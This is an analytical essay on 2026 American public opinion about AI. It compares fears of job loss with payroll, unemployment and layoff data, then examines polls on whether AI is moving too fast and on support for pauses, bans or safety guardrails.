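News coverage is another possible cause, because people know their own workplace firsthand but learn about the national job market largely from the media. Some of that coverage is alarming. In June, Garekar (2026) wrote in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*, published in Singapore's Straits Times, that more than 115,000 jobs had already been lost to AI that year. That number probably counts announced layoffs, some of which hadn't happened yet.

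The polling company Change Research saw signs of media influence in its February survey of 1,741 voters, reported in *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026). Among voters who said AI had already changed their lives, 37% called the change mostly negative and 33% mostly positive. Among those who expected AI to change their lives over the next five years, 43% expected mostly negative changes and 25% mostly positive ones. The company concluded that "fear-driven narratives are widely accepted". But the survey compared people's views of the present and the future, not their views of their own lives and the country, and people may expect worse from AI simply because they expect it to become more powerful.

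The party figures are better evidence of outside influence. Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to expect fewer job opportunities, yet employed Democrats and Republicans were about equally worried about their own jobs. This would make sense if people based their national forecasts partly on what politicians and the media said but judged their own jobs by what they saw at work. However, the 14-point party gap on the Reuters/Ipsos household question counts against this explanation. So does the 9-point rise in concern about one's own job over a year in which the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose by 14 points. If news coverage affected only people's view of the country, worry about their own jobs should have stayed roughly level.

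Quinnipiac's Tamilla Triantoro suggested that people are reluctant to "picture themselves on the losing end of that disruption". Psychologists call this optimism bias. It would produce a gap in every group, as in the table, but so would the difference between the questions, so these polls can't separate the two explanations. Showing bias would require evidence that workers underestimate their own risk. There is little sign of that so far, since the 30% who were concerned far outnumber the roughly 3% of workers who said in a summer survey that they had already lost a job to AI.

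### Official employment figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' two main monthly measures are a count of jobs on employers' payrolls and a household survey of who is working or looking for work. In November 2026 they seemed to conflict. Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* that payrolls shrank by 6,000, when economists had expected a gain of about 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4%, its lowest level since January 2025. The bureau also cut its estimate of September's job growth from 60,000 to 3,000, which shows how much a single month's figure can change.

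Payrolls and unemployment can fall together when people leave the workforce. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the number of people working or seeking work fell by about 178,000 in November and by 1 million over the year. AP's *US loses 6,000 jobs but unemployment falls* (2026) attributes the smaller supply of workers to the Trump administration's immigration crackdown and the retirement of baby boomers. Some economists now think the country could add almost no jobs each month without unemployment rising.

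This makes payroll growth a poor test of AI's effects. A loss of 6,000 jobs in one month might once have meant that employers needed fewer workers, but now it could equally mean that they couldn't find enough.

AI doesn't look like an obvious cause of the job cuts in November's shrinking industries either. Hotels, restaurants and bars lost more than 26,000 jobs, and transportation and warehousing lost nearly 13,000. Rainey reported that manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs, helped by heavy investment in AI.

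None of these figures records why a job disappeared. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that natural disasters, economic disruptions and seasonal trends also affect the unemployment rate and claims for unemployment benefits. AI's effect is especially hard to isolate because companies are adopting it in many kinds of workplaces at once. The unemployment rate also leaves out anyone who has stopped looking for work, including graduates who gave up and went back to school.

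### Young workers in exposed occupations

Economists look for AI's effects by comparing occupations that are more and less "exposed" to it. One common measure of exposure is based on how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help people finish in half the time or less. This measure describes what AI could do, not what employers use it for.

The most detailed US evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at the firms they studied grew by about 6% overall and by 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

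Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The shortfall came from weaker hiring. An employer that stops recruiting junior programmers, for example, can shrink its staff without firing anyone. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and that decline was at least as large in occupations highly exposed to AI as in those with little exposure. A wave of AI layoffs would have produced the opposite pattern.

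It is uncertain whether AI caused the shortfall. Employment of young workers grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Controlling for how many people in each occupation had been to college halved the difference to 9 points. Also controlling for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8 points, which could be due to chance. The education control may remove the effect of something other than AI, such as a weak job market for graduates generally. It may also remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is best at the kind of work graduates do.

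The data have other weaknesses. Employment trends in occupations more and less exposed to AI had diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and shows a larger divergence than national surveys do.

Two findings are evidence that AI is a cause. The shortfall kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use AI to assist their own work. I think AI probably caused some of the shortfall, but nobody has shown how much.

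Earlier recessions hit young workers in AI-exposed jobs about as hard as the recent decline has. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, measured how far young workers' employment in exposed jobs fell relative to other jobs, then subtracted the same comparison for older workers. In public records from employers, the relative decline was about 16% by the end of 2025, compared with about 15% around the 2001 recession and 18% around the 2008–09 recession. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions, but their employment has held up recently. Meng and Chen concluded that they couldn't attribute the recent decline to AI from their data.

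They also used the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the unemployment rate, with data through September 2026. The relative decline in that survey was about 12%, but it shrank to 2% when they weighted every combination of occupation, state and month equally.

Studies of unemployment disagree as well. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, 2026) found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, which fits the payroll evidence on hiring, but they weren't losing jobs faster. An earlier study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, described in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first*, had found that unemployment rose less in exposed occupations. The Brookings review also cites research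 that found job postings fell more in exposed occupations, but the decline began in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied June through August 2026, when a new class of graduates was seeking work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one, but it still showed no significant increase. This result is compatible with Kaymak's, because recent graduates also work in occupations with little exposure to AI, and gains there could hide losses in more exposed occupations.

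The Budget Lab at Yale found no clear link between AI use and employment in its October 14 analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). For an earlier edition, which its researchers summarized in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the lab tracked the mix of occupations across the workforce for 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found it broadly stable. This method would detect AI eliminating whole occupations, but it could miss a company replacing three junior accountants with two experienced ones and a chatbot, because the occupational mix would barely change.

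### Layoffs that employers and workers blame on AI

Employers' explanations suggest that AI is becoming a more common reason for layoffs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that sells services to companies laying off staff, tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) put the November total at 75,321. Employers attributed 20,992 of those cuts to AI, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. *Challenger Report* (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2025) gives the comparable AI figure for 2025.

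| Announced job cuts, January–November | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed to AI | 54,694 | 142,393 | +160% |
| All other reasons | 1,116,127 | 550,117 | −51% |
| Total | 1,170,821 | 692,510 | −41% |

Announced job cuts related to AI more than doubled from the same months of 2025, while cuts for other reasons halved. Over half of the decline in total cuts came from government, which had announced nearly 300,000 in those months of 2025. AI's share of all announced cuts rose from about 5% to 21%, partly because the government's layoffs had ended.

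US employers have roughly 160 million people on their payrolls, so 142,393 cuts amount to about one job in 1,100. But the companies citing AI now include consumer-goods makers and insurers as well as technology companies, according to Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, quoted in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

These numbers cover planned job cuts, some of which will take years. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Employers also supply the reasons for the cuts, and a company with falling sales might prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. But the count misses small, unannounced layoffs and jobs that employers leave unfilled, which is where the payroll data suggest most of the harm lies.

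The number is much larger when workers themselves are asked. Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, had YouGov ask 1,250 workers in July and August whether they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. About 3% said yes and a similar share weren't sure, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). About 6% said they had gotten a kind of job that did not exist before AI, and 9% reported a promotion they linked to AI.

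Three percent of 160 million workers would be nearly 5 million people, more than 20 times the 214,218 AI-related cuts that Challenger's firm has counted since 2023. The true number could be anywhere between the two. Only about 38 respondents said yes, so a handful of careless answers could skew the result, and laid-off workers often don't know why they lost their jobs. For instance, a freelance writer who spoke to Reuters only suspected that AI had contributed to her job loss.

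Counts that compare jobs lost with jobs gained are even weaker evidence. The Washington Times (2026) cites an estimate by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from technology companies, that AI had eliminated about 12,700 jobs while data centers created 119,900. Building a data center employs many people for a short time, so these may not be lasting replacements. A count of layoffs alone also leaves out rehiring. In a survey by the workforce firm Careerminds, also cited by the newspaper, roughly a third of companies that had made AI-focused layoffs later rehired for 25% to 50% of the roles.

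### Whether the evidence tests the public's forecast

Job losses measured by late 2026 neither confirmed nor contradicted the public's forecast, because Gallup asked about the next ten years, through 2036, and Pew about the next 20. Many jobs could still be lost in the 2030s even though unemployment was low in 2026. A hiring slump among 22-to-25-year-olds could be the start of a wider decline, or it could fade as earlier slumps did.

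The evidence contradicts the stronger claim that AI has already put a large share of Americans out of work. In Fox's April poll, which asked about the present, 56% of registered voters said AI hurts job creation. They may well have been right about young people seeking work in occupations exposed to AI. Neither the payroll records nor the official figures show such an effect across the whole economy, although monthly revisions of tens of thousands of jobs could easily hide a small one.

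## Whether AI is moving too fast: slowing down or stopping

Employment data showed no general loss of jobs to AI, but most Americans in 2026 thought the technology was moving too fast. Depending on the poll, between about half and 71% said so, and about 80% preferred a careful approach when the only alternative was rapid advancement. In a September poll, CBS News offered slowing AI development and stopping it as separate answers, and concluded that Americans want to slow it but not stop it.

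### The AP-NORC poll

In an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, twelve days before the walkout, 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow", according to the AP's report (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults online and by telephone from September 24 to 28, drawing them from AmeriSpeak, NORC's probability panel.

AP-NORC also asked how important different goals should be in the US government's approach to AI. About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said so of protecting workers. Most also said so of minimizing environmental harm and growing the economy. Only about half said so of promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, which is Trump's main reason for rejecting a slowdown.

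Democrats and Republicans gave similar importance to human control, workers and innovation, according to AP-NORC's own summary, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Republicans put more weight than Democrats on economic growth and competing with China, and Democrats put more on the environment.

Respondents rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them. If eight in ten wanted human control and half wanted innovation, at least three in ten wanted both (80 + 50 − 100 = 30). A freeze on more powerful AI might support human control but slow innovation, and these ratings don't show which goal those people would give up.

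### Why the results on pace differ

Three other pollsters asked about the pace of AI in 2026 and got nearly the same answers. Fox News (2026) asked in January, and RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the exact percentages. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) covers a February survey. YouGov (2026), polling for The Economist, asked in early May and twice more by the end of July.

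The last column of the table leaves out everyone who didn't choose one of the three speeds.

| Poll (2026) | Respondents | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Everyone else | Too fast, among those who chose a speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% | 60% |
| Pew Research Center, February 17–23 | 5,119 adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
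| Economist/YouGov, May 9–11 | About 1,500 adults | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% | 71% |
| Economist/YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 1,604 adult citizens | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| Economist/YouGov, July 25–27 | 1,559 adult citizens | 63% | 24% | 2% | 11% | 71% |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

The two YouGov polls in May, taken less than three weeks apart, show how much a "don't know" option matters. In the first, the three speeds account for every respondent. In the second, according to YouGov's topline, the question was "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?", and 12% chose "Don't know". The share saying "too quickly" was 6 points lower in the second poll but 3 points higher among people who chose a speed, so the lower share is not good evidence that Americans had become calmer about AI.

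YouGov's summer polls don't show growing alarm about AI's pace either. Among people who rated the pace, 71% said AI was moving too fast in early May, 74% around the start of June and 71% in late July. YouGov's October figure was also 71%, but it was a share of registered voters, who may be less likely than other adults to answer "don't know".

AP-NORC's 64% and Pew's 63% are probably less similar than they look. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer and 16% chose it, while nearly all of AP-NORC's respondents picked a speed. Among respondents who picked a speed, Pew's share was 10 points higher than AP-NORC's.

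AP-NORC and Fox have the two lowest figures in the last column and the two highest shares for "too slow". Both asked about AI in the United States, whereas Pew and YouGov asked whether AI was advancing too quickly without naming a country. Mentioning the United States may remind some people of competition with China, and those who fear falling behind have a reason to say American AI is too slow. Fox's poll also differed in other ways, since it surveyed only registered voters and asked about the *use* of AI. Someone could think AI use is spreading too fast in schools and offices but have no view on how quickly companies build new models.

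### From half of voters to eight in ten

Some results fall well outside the range in the table. The lowest comes from a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, half of whom said AI was moving too fast. A new organization commissioned the poll (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*, Semafor). The organization's founder, Alex Bores, was a top target of the AI industry during his failed run for Congress in New York.

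Bores's group had no obvious reason to want a low number, so its sponsorship probably doesn't explain the gap. Polling only registered voters probably doesn't explain it either, since 71% of the registered voters in YouGov's October poll said AI was advancing too quickly. Undecided voters could explain much of it. If 16% were unsure, as in Pew's poll, half of all voters would be 60% of those who chose a speed, the same share as in Fox's January poll.

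In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked adults how the pace of AI development compared with what they had expected, and 51% said it was faster, 38% about as fast and 8% slower. These answers don't show whether people think AI is moving too fast, because an investor pleased with AI's progress and someone who wants to ban it could both say it was faster than expected.

The highest figure comes from Fox's poll of 1,001 registered voters on December 12–15, 2025. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that eight in ten favored developing AI carefully to manage potential risks to the country, while two in ten preferred advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Essentially all respondents gave one of these two answers, so the poll did not separately count people who thought the current pace was fine.

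Fox's January poll is a good check on that result because the same two firms, one Democratic and one Republican, ran both polls. They drew registered voters at random from a national voter file and interviewed most of them by phone. About 80% chose the careful approach in the earlier poll, but six weeks later only 59% said AI use was moving too quickly. The gap of about 21 points is far larger than the roughly 4-point margin of error for the difference between the polls.

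The answer choices explain the difference much better than a change in opinion does, though opinion may have moved a little over those weeks. In January, 33% of voters said AI was moving at the right pace. If everyone who thought it was moving too fast would also have chosen "careful", another 21% of voters must have preferred caution without thinking AI was moving too fast. Most of them would have to come from that 33%, and they could reasonably believe companies were already being careful enough.

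Other polls that set caution against speed got similar results. In the 2025 Axios Harris 100 Poll, 77% said companies should get AI right even if that meant slower progress, and 23% favored rapid advances, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). In a July 2024 poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an advocacy group, three-quarters of Democrats and the same share of Republicans chose a "careful, controlled approach" over moving as fast as possible to be first.

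The cautious answer to all of these questions sounds responsible, and few people will say they want companies to rush and make mistakes. The results are good evidence that Americans don't want AI developed quickly regardless of the consequences, but they don't reliably measure how many want it to move more slowly than it does now.

### Party and age

Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say AI was moving too fast in every poll that broke down the answers by party, but majorities of both parties said so.

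| Poll (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov, May 9–11 | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| Economist/YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Economist/YouGov, July 25–27 | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 76% | 54% | 22 |

The widening gap may mean Republicans became more comfortable with AI's pace over the summer. In YouGov's polls, the share of Republicans saying AI is moving "too quickly" fell by 10 points in two months. YouGov weights its samples to be about one-third Republican, so the margin of error for that change is about 8 points. The fall is probably real but could be small. Trump's September rejection of a slowdown can't have caused it, because YouGov finished its July poll weeks earlier.

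In the YouGov poll that ended on June 1, 59% of independents said AI was moving "too quickly", the lowest share of any party group, but only 19% thought the pace was about right, compared with 28% of Republicans. Most of the remaining fifth or so of independents must have been unsure, because very few said "too slowly".

Polls differ on whether younger or older people are more concerned about AI's speed. In AP-NORC's September poll, people under 30 were more worried about it than people aged 60 and over. In YouGov's early May poll, 79% of people aged 65 and over said AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of people under 30. In Fox's January poll, voters aged 65 and over were also more likely than those under 30 to say this.

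YouGov's use of volunteers can't be the whole explanation, because Fox sampled voters at random and found the same age pattern. AP-NORC's poll is the most recent of the three, so young people may have changed their minds during 2026, which would fit the sharp rise in their pessimism about jobs. It is impossible to tell whether they did without a pollster repeating the same question to large samples of young adults.

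Wording can also reverse the age pattern. In Fox's December poll, voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to favor the careful approach, but in January the older group was more likely to say AI was moving too quickly. The two groups are unlikely to have swapped views within six weeks. The December question mentioned China and the January question was only about pace, so older voters may have disliked the speed of AI but accepted it as necessary to stay ahead of China.

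### Slowing and stopping as separate answers

Most of these polls don't show whether respondents want AI development to slow down or to stop. CBS News tried to separate the two views in its September poll of 2,051 adults. Hendrix reported that 55% wanted AI research and development to stop or slow down.

CBS News summarized the result as Americans wanting to "slow development but not stop it". If this is right, more people chose slowing than stopping, so at most 27% of adults chose stopping. CBS also promoted its video report with the claim that *most* Americans wanted slower development. Taken literally, this means more than 50% chose slowing and less than 5% chose stopping. But headline writers often use "most" loosely, so 27% is the safer upper limit.

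Support for stopping AI development was far lower in the CBS poll than in AP-NORC's, where it was 64%. Only a modest majority of CBS's respondents, 55%, chose either slowing or stopping.

Many people must have considered AI dangerous and still preferred something short of stopping it. In the same poll, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and CBS found more pessimism than optimism about AI overall.

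News coverage may have made slowing down a more familiar choice than stopping. Ortutay and Sanders reported that leaders of AI companies were calling that month for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Someone who had heard Dario Amodei ask the industry to moderate its pace could have picked "slow down" as the sensible expert position. The walkout that made "freeze" a slogan didn't happen until the following month.

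The wording may also have reduced support for stopping. CBS did not say under what conditions development could resume, so respondents could have taken "stop" to mean forever. The October protesters wanted a freeze that would end once public rules were in place. A person who rejects a permanent stop might accept a temporary one, particularly if the question says what would end it. The CBS result is therefore strong evidence against broad support for ending AI development, but weaker evidence about support for the protesters' freeze.

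Quinnipiac's 77% doesn't settle this, because its question, which included a safety condition, also combined stopping with slowing down. Some of the 22-point gap between the two polls may come from people who would accept a halt only if it was temporary, or who only wanted a slower pace until safety tests were complete.

### What "too fast" leaves open

People who think AI is moving too fast can want very different things done about it. One person might want safety tests before companies release new models, while others might want slower research or a complete halt. Some may think nothing can be done. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who told the AP that he feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, also said of AI, "It's going to evolve."

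More people say AI is moving too fast (64% in AP-NORC's September poll) than want it slowed or stopped (55% in CBS's September poll). The 9-point difference has a margin of error of about 4 points. If everyone who wanted to slow or stop AI also thought it was moving too fast, about one in seven of those who said "too fast" wanted neither. At most about four in ten of them (27/64) wanted to stop development. These are rough estimates because the polls had different respondents and question wording.

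Answers about pace don't show that people oppose or dislike AI, because a person can like a technology and want more time to adapt to it. Advocates and reporters often treat them as if they do. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a memo from one of the walkout's partner groups, states that voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI’s development and deployment". Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) used YouGov's 71% as an example of disdain for AI.

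In a March 2026 Ipsos poll cited in Public Citizen's memo, 66% of Americans said that AI development needs to slow down, and 76% said that people need to keep up with its advancement. At least 42% agreed with both statements (66 + 76 − 100). Those people apparently expected AI to keep advancing and planned to live with it.

Some of the 80% of voters who favored a careful approach in Fox's poll did not want the government to oversee AI, though the memo also lists that figure under the heading "Americans Are Demanding Stronger AI Regulation". When Fox asked the same voters who should oversee AI, 28% chose the tech industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. Even if everyone who favored rapid advancement chose the industry or no regulation, at least 18% of all voters wanted a careful approach without government control.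 Women and younger voters, who were among the most likely to favor caution, also leaned toward letting the industry monitor its own products.

Some people would accept slower AI development but aren't seeking it. In a 2025 Gallup survey cited in the memo, 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly. A year later, 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. A voter who is content with today's speed could support safety and data security rules, and accept a delay if they caused one, without wanting a law to halt research.

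Beliefs about catastrophe also explain only part of the concern about pace. In YouGov's poll of May 29–June 1, 22% agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, while 50% disagreed and 28% were unsure. Since 65% said AI was advancing too quickly, at least 43% of adults held that view without accepting the most drastic argument for a ban. They may have had other reasons to want a halt, including jobs, but their answers about speed don't show whether they did. In the same poll, 65% agreed that AI will open up new ways of doing things that people can't yet imagine.

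The 64% isn't a strict upper limit on support for a freeze, however. Someone might think AI is moving at about the right pace and still agree to pause it if a pollster mentions that its safety is unproven. In its October 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that 64% of adults wanted an immediate pause and about 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. At least 37% must have supported both, though companies can't do both at once. CBS's question would have made those people choose between slowing and stopping, and they could have chosen either.

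## Polls that ask about a pause, a moratorium or a ban

Most polls that ask about a halt to AI development have found majorities in favor. Support was usually between 63% and 69% from April 2023 to September 2026. But when a June 2026 poll offered mandatory safety rules as the alternative, only 21% of likely voters chose a ban.

### The Data for Progress poll

On September 9, 2026, six weeks before the walkout, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress released the poll closest to the protesters' demand. The firm asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar proposal to pause advanced AI development temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently. The progressive news site Common Dreams reported that 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it, which leaves about 7% undecided. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among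 Republicans.

For a sample of 1,300, the margin of error is at least ±2.7 points, and for a party that makes up a third of the sample, nearly ±5. The Republican majority is therefore too large to be due to chance. The 9-point gap between the parties probably reflects a real difference too, though the true difference could be small.

Common Dreams doesn't give the question's wording, name a funder, or say whether respondents heard arguments against the proposal or learned who was sponsoring it. Each of these could have affected the results. Data for Progress has worked with advocacy groups before, for example on a 2024 poll with Accountable Tech that Public Citizen lists in its memo.

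The party figures weakly suggest that the poll didn't name the bill's sponsors. Sanders is one of the best-known politicians on the American left, so naming him would probably have put off some Republicans, and 63% would be high Republican support for a bill they knew was his. However, the Associated Press reported that few Americans think either party has an advantage in handling AI. If people don't yet see AI as a partisan issue, his name may have made little difference.

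Voters were responding to a summary of the bill. Sanders and Casar had announced the bill only six days before Data for Progress released its results, and they did not unveil it until September 23, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026). Voters who liked the idea of a pause might have felt differently about prison terms of up to 20 years for evading it.

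The proposal also combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so a voter who wanted only the pause had to accept or reject both. The 68% support therefore doesn't show which measure people liked.

### Other polls that name a halt

Pollsters have asked about an AI pause since at least April 2023, shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months. YouGov (2023) told 20,810 adults about the letter, including its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The poll is too old to describe opinion in 2026, but it is a useful baseline.

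Two polls came out in the second half of 2025. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports a survey that the polling company paid for itself. The other was for the Future of Life Institute, and the polling firm's full report is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The institute released the results alongside a statement signed by celebrities and Nobel laureates that called for a ban on superintelligence, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. (The institute is also a donor to Transformer's publisher.)

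*AI Principles* (2026) is the topline of a February poll, apparently commissioned by the same institute, that asked likely voters to rate statements about how society should govern AI. In June, the AI Policy Institute asked about a ban in several ways, and its *AI Toplines* (2026) contains the full questions.

| Date | Pollster or topline | Respondents | Halt in the question | For | Against | Undecided or other |
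|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | YouGov | 20,810 adults | Six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 69% | 13% | 18% |
| July 30–August 4, 2025 | Verasight | 1,509 adults | Temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% | 16% | 17% |
| September 29–October 5, 2025 | Bryson Gillette, for the Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults | Immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% | 36% opposed, neutral or unsure | Included at left |
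| Same poll | Bryson Gillette | 2,000 adults | No superhuman AI, either ever or until confirmed controllable and safe | 64% | 16% | 20% |
| February 19–20, 2026 | *AI Principles* | 1,004 likely voters | No superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support | 69% | 9% | 24% |
| June 10–11, 2026 | AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
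| Same poll | AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | The same temporary ban, or mandatory guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Same poll | AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | No AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| September 2026 | Data for Progress | More than 1,300 likely voters | Temporary pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% | 7% |

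Rounding makes some rows add up to slightly more or less than 100%.

Seven of the nine results fall within a 6-point range, even though the questions described different kinds of pauses and bans. Three of the seven asked about superintelligence or superhuman AI, wholly or in part. The AI Policy Institute asked about a ban on anything more powerful than the models of June 2026. YouGov asked about a six-month pause, while a ban that ends only when AI is proven safe could last for decades.

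Support also barely changed over time, from 69% in 2023 to 68% in September 2026, although expectations of job losses rose considerably in the second half of that period. Because support stayed about the same while the proposals and circumstances changed, it may reflect a general preference for caution more than a judgment about any particular proposal.

The sponsors are another reason for caution. Six of the nine rows come from the Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Institute, which both want stricter AI rules. None comes from the AI industry or its allies, who might have chosen different alternatives or mentioned the downsides. The major nonpartisan polls that reporters cited around the protests mostly asked about jobs, pace or regulation. Quinnipiac came closest to asking about a halt, but it combined stopping with slowing down.

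### When safety rules are an option

The largest difference in the table comes from a single poll. The AI Policy Institute described three approaches to regulation and had voters choose between them two at a time:

- **No regulation:** People who use AI illegally are responsible for what they do, and the companies that make it face no new rules.
- **Guardrails:** Companies must build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including measures that stop AI from helping to create bioweapons or escaping human control.
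- **Ban:** Building AI more powerful than today's is illegal for now, until research proves that such systems would be safe.

Voters preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78% to 8%. They also preferred the ban to no regulation, by 63% to 17%, but preferred guardrails to the ban by 66% to 21%. If all 1,007 voters answered all three questions, as they appear to have done, at least 42% of them (63 − 21) chose the ban over no regulation but didn't choose it over guardrails. That is two-thirds of those who chose the ban over no regulation.

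The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets support for the ban mainly as a rejection of having no rules. That conclusion is more credible because the institute was writing about its own poll, but the institute also campaigns for mandatory standards and may like a result that makes them look moderate.

Other polls that offered a middle option also found that only a minority chose a full stop. In an older AI Policy Institute poll, *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, voters chose among four approaches, from pausing AI entirely to letting companies develop it freely. Mandatory safety standards got 80%, so at most 20% chose a full pause. In CBS News' September 2026 poll, which also offered slowing down, at most 27% chose to stop.

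Support for a halt seems to depend more on whether the poll offers a moderate alternative than on whether the halt has an end point. CBS attached no end date or condition to "stop", which might explain its low figure. The AI Policy Institute's June poll makes that explanation less convincing, because its ban was temporary and would end once research had proved more powerful systems safe, but it got only 21% against guardrails.

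The wording favored guardrails over a ban, though. Guardrails were described as preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under control, while the description of the ban named no dangers it would prevent. Few people would reject such guardrails if they believed they would work, and anyone who doubted that companies could build them could say so only by choosing the ban.

The question also made respondents choose between guardrails and a ban, while the October protesters wanted a freeze that would last until public rules were in place. The Sanders–Casar pause would likewise last until a regulator had set rules. A voter could prefer guardrails to a ban and still support a freeze as a way to get guardrails. The 21% therefore probably underestimates support for the protesters' freeze.

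### Party differences

The AI Policy Institute's results by party show that both parties' voters abandoned the ban when they could choose guardrails.

| Proposal (2026) | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban over no regulation | 73% | 60% | 56% |
| Temporary ban over guardrails | 26% | 19% | 18% |
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can show control | 84% | 79% | 83% |
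| Sanders–Casar proposal (Data for Progress) | 72% | 70% | 63% |

Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to choose the ban over no regulation, but only 8 points more likely to choose it over guardrails. Part of the 17-point gap exists because more Republicans than Democrats chose no regulation (24% compared with 11%).

The Republican majority that prefers a ban to no regulation is less certain than the one in the Data for Progress poll. The full sample's margin of ±4.2 points implies an effective sample size of about 540. For Republicans alone, roughly a third of the sample, the margin is about ±7 points, so their true support could be just under half. The institute recruited from online opt-in panels and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. It reports that YouGov got similar results in 2023 when it repeated some of the institute's earlier questions.

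### Conditions and time limits

The table shows little sign that adding "until proven safe" raises support for a pause, even though the phrase implies that the halt will end and gives a reason for it. The Future of Life Institute's pause until AI is proven safe got 64%, Verasight's pause until stronger regulations got 67%, and YouGov's six-month pause, which had no safety condition, got 69%. The comparison is rough because YouGov asked two years earlier and mentioned the technology leaders' warning, but its result shows that a pause can get majority support without a safety condition.

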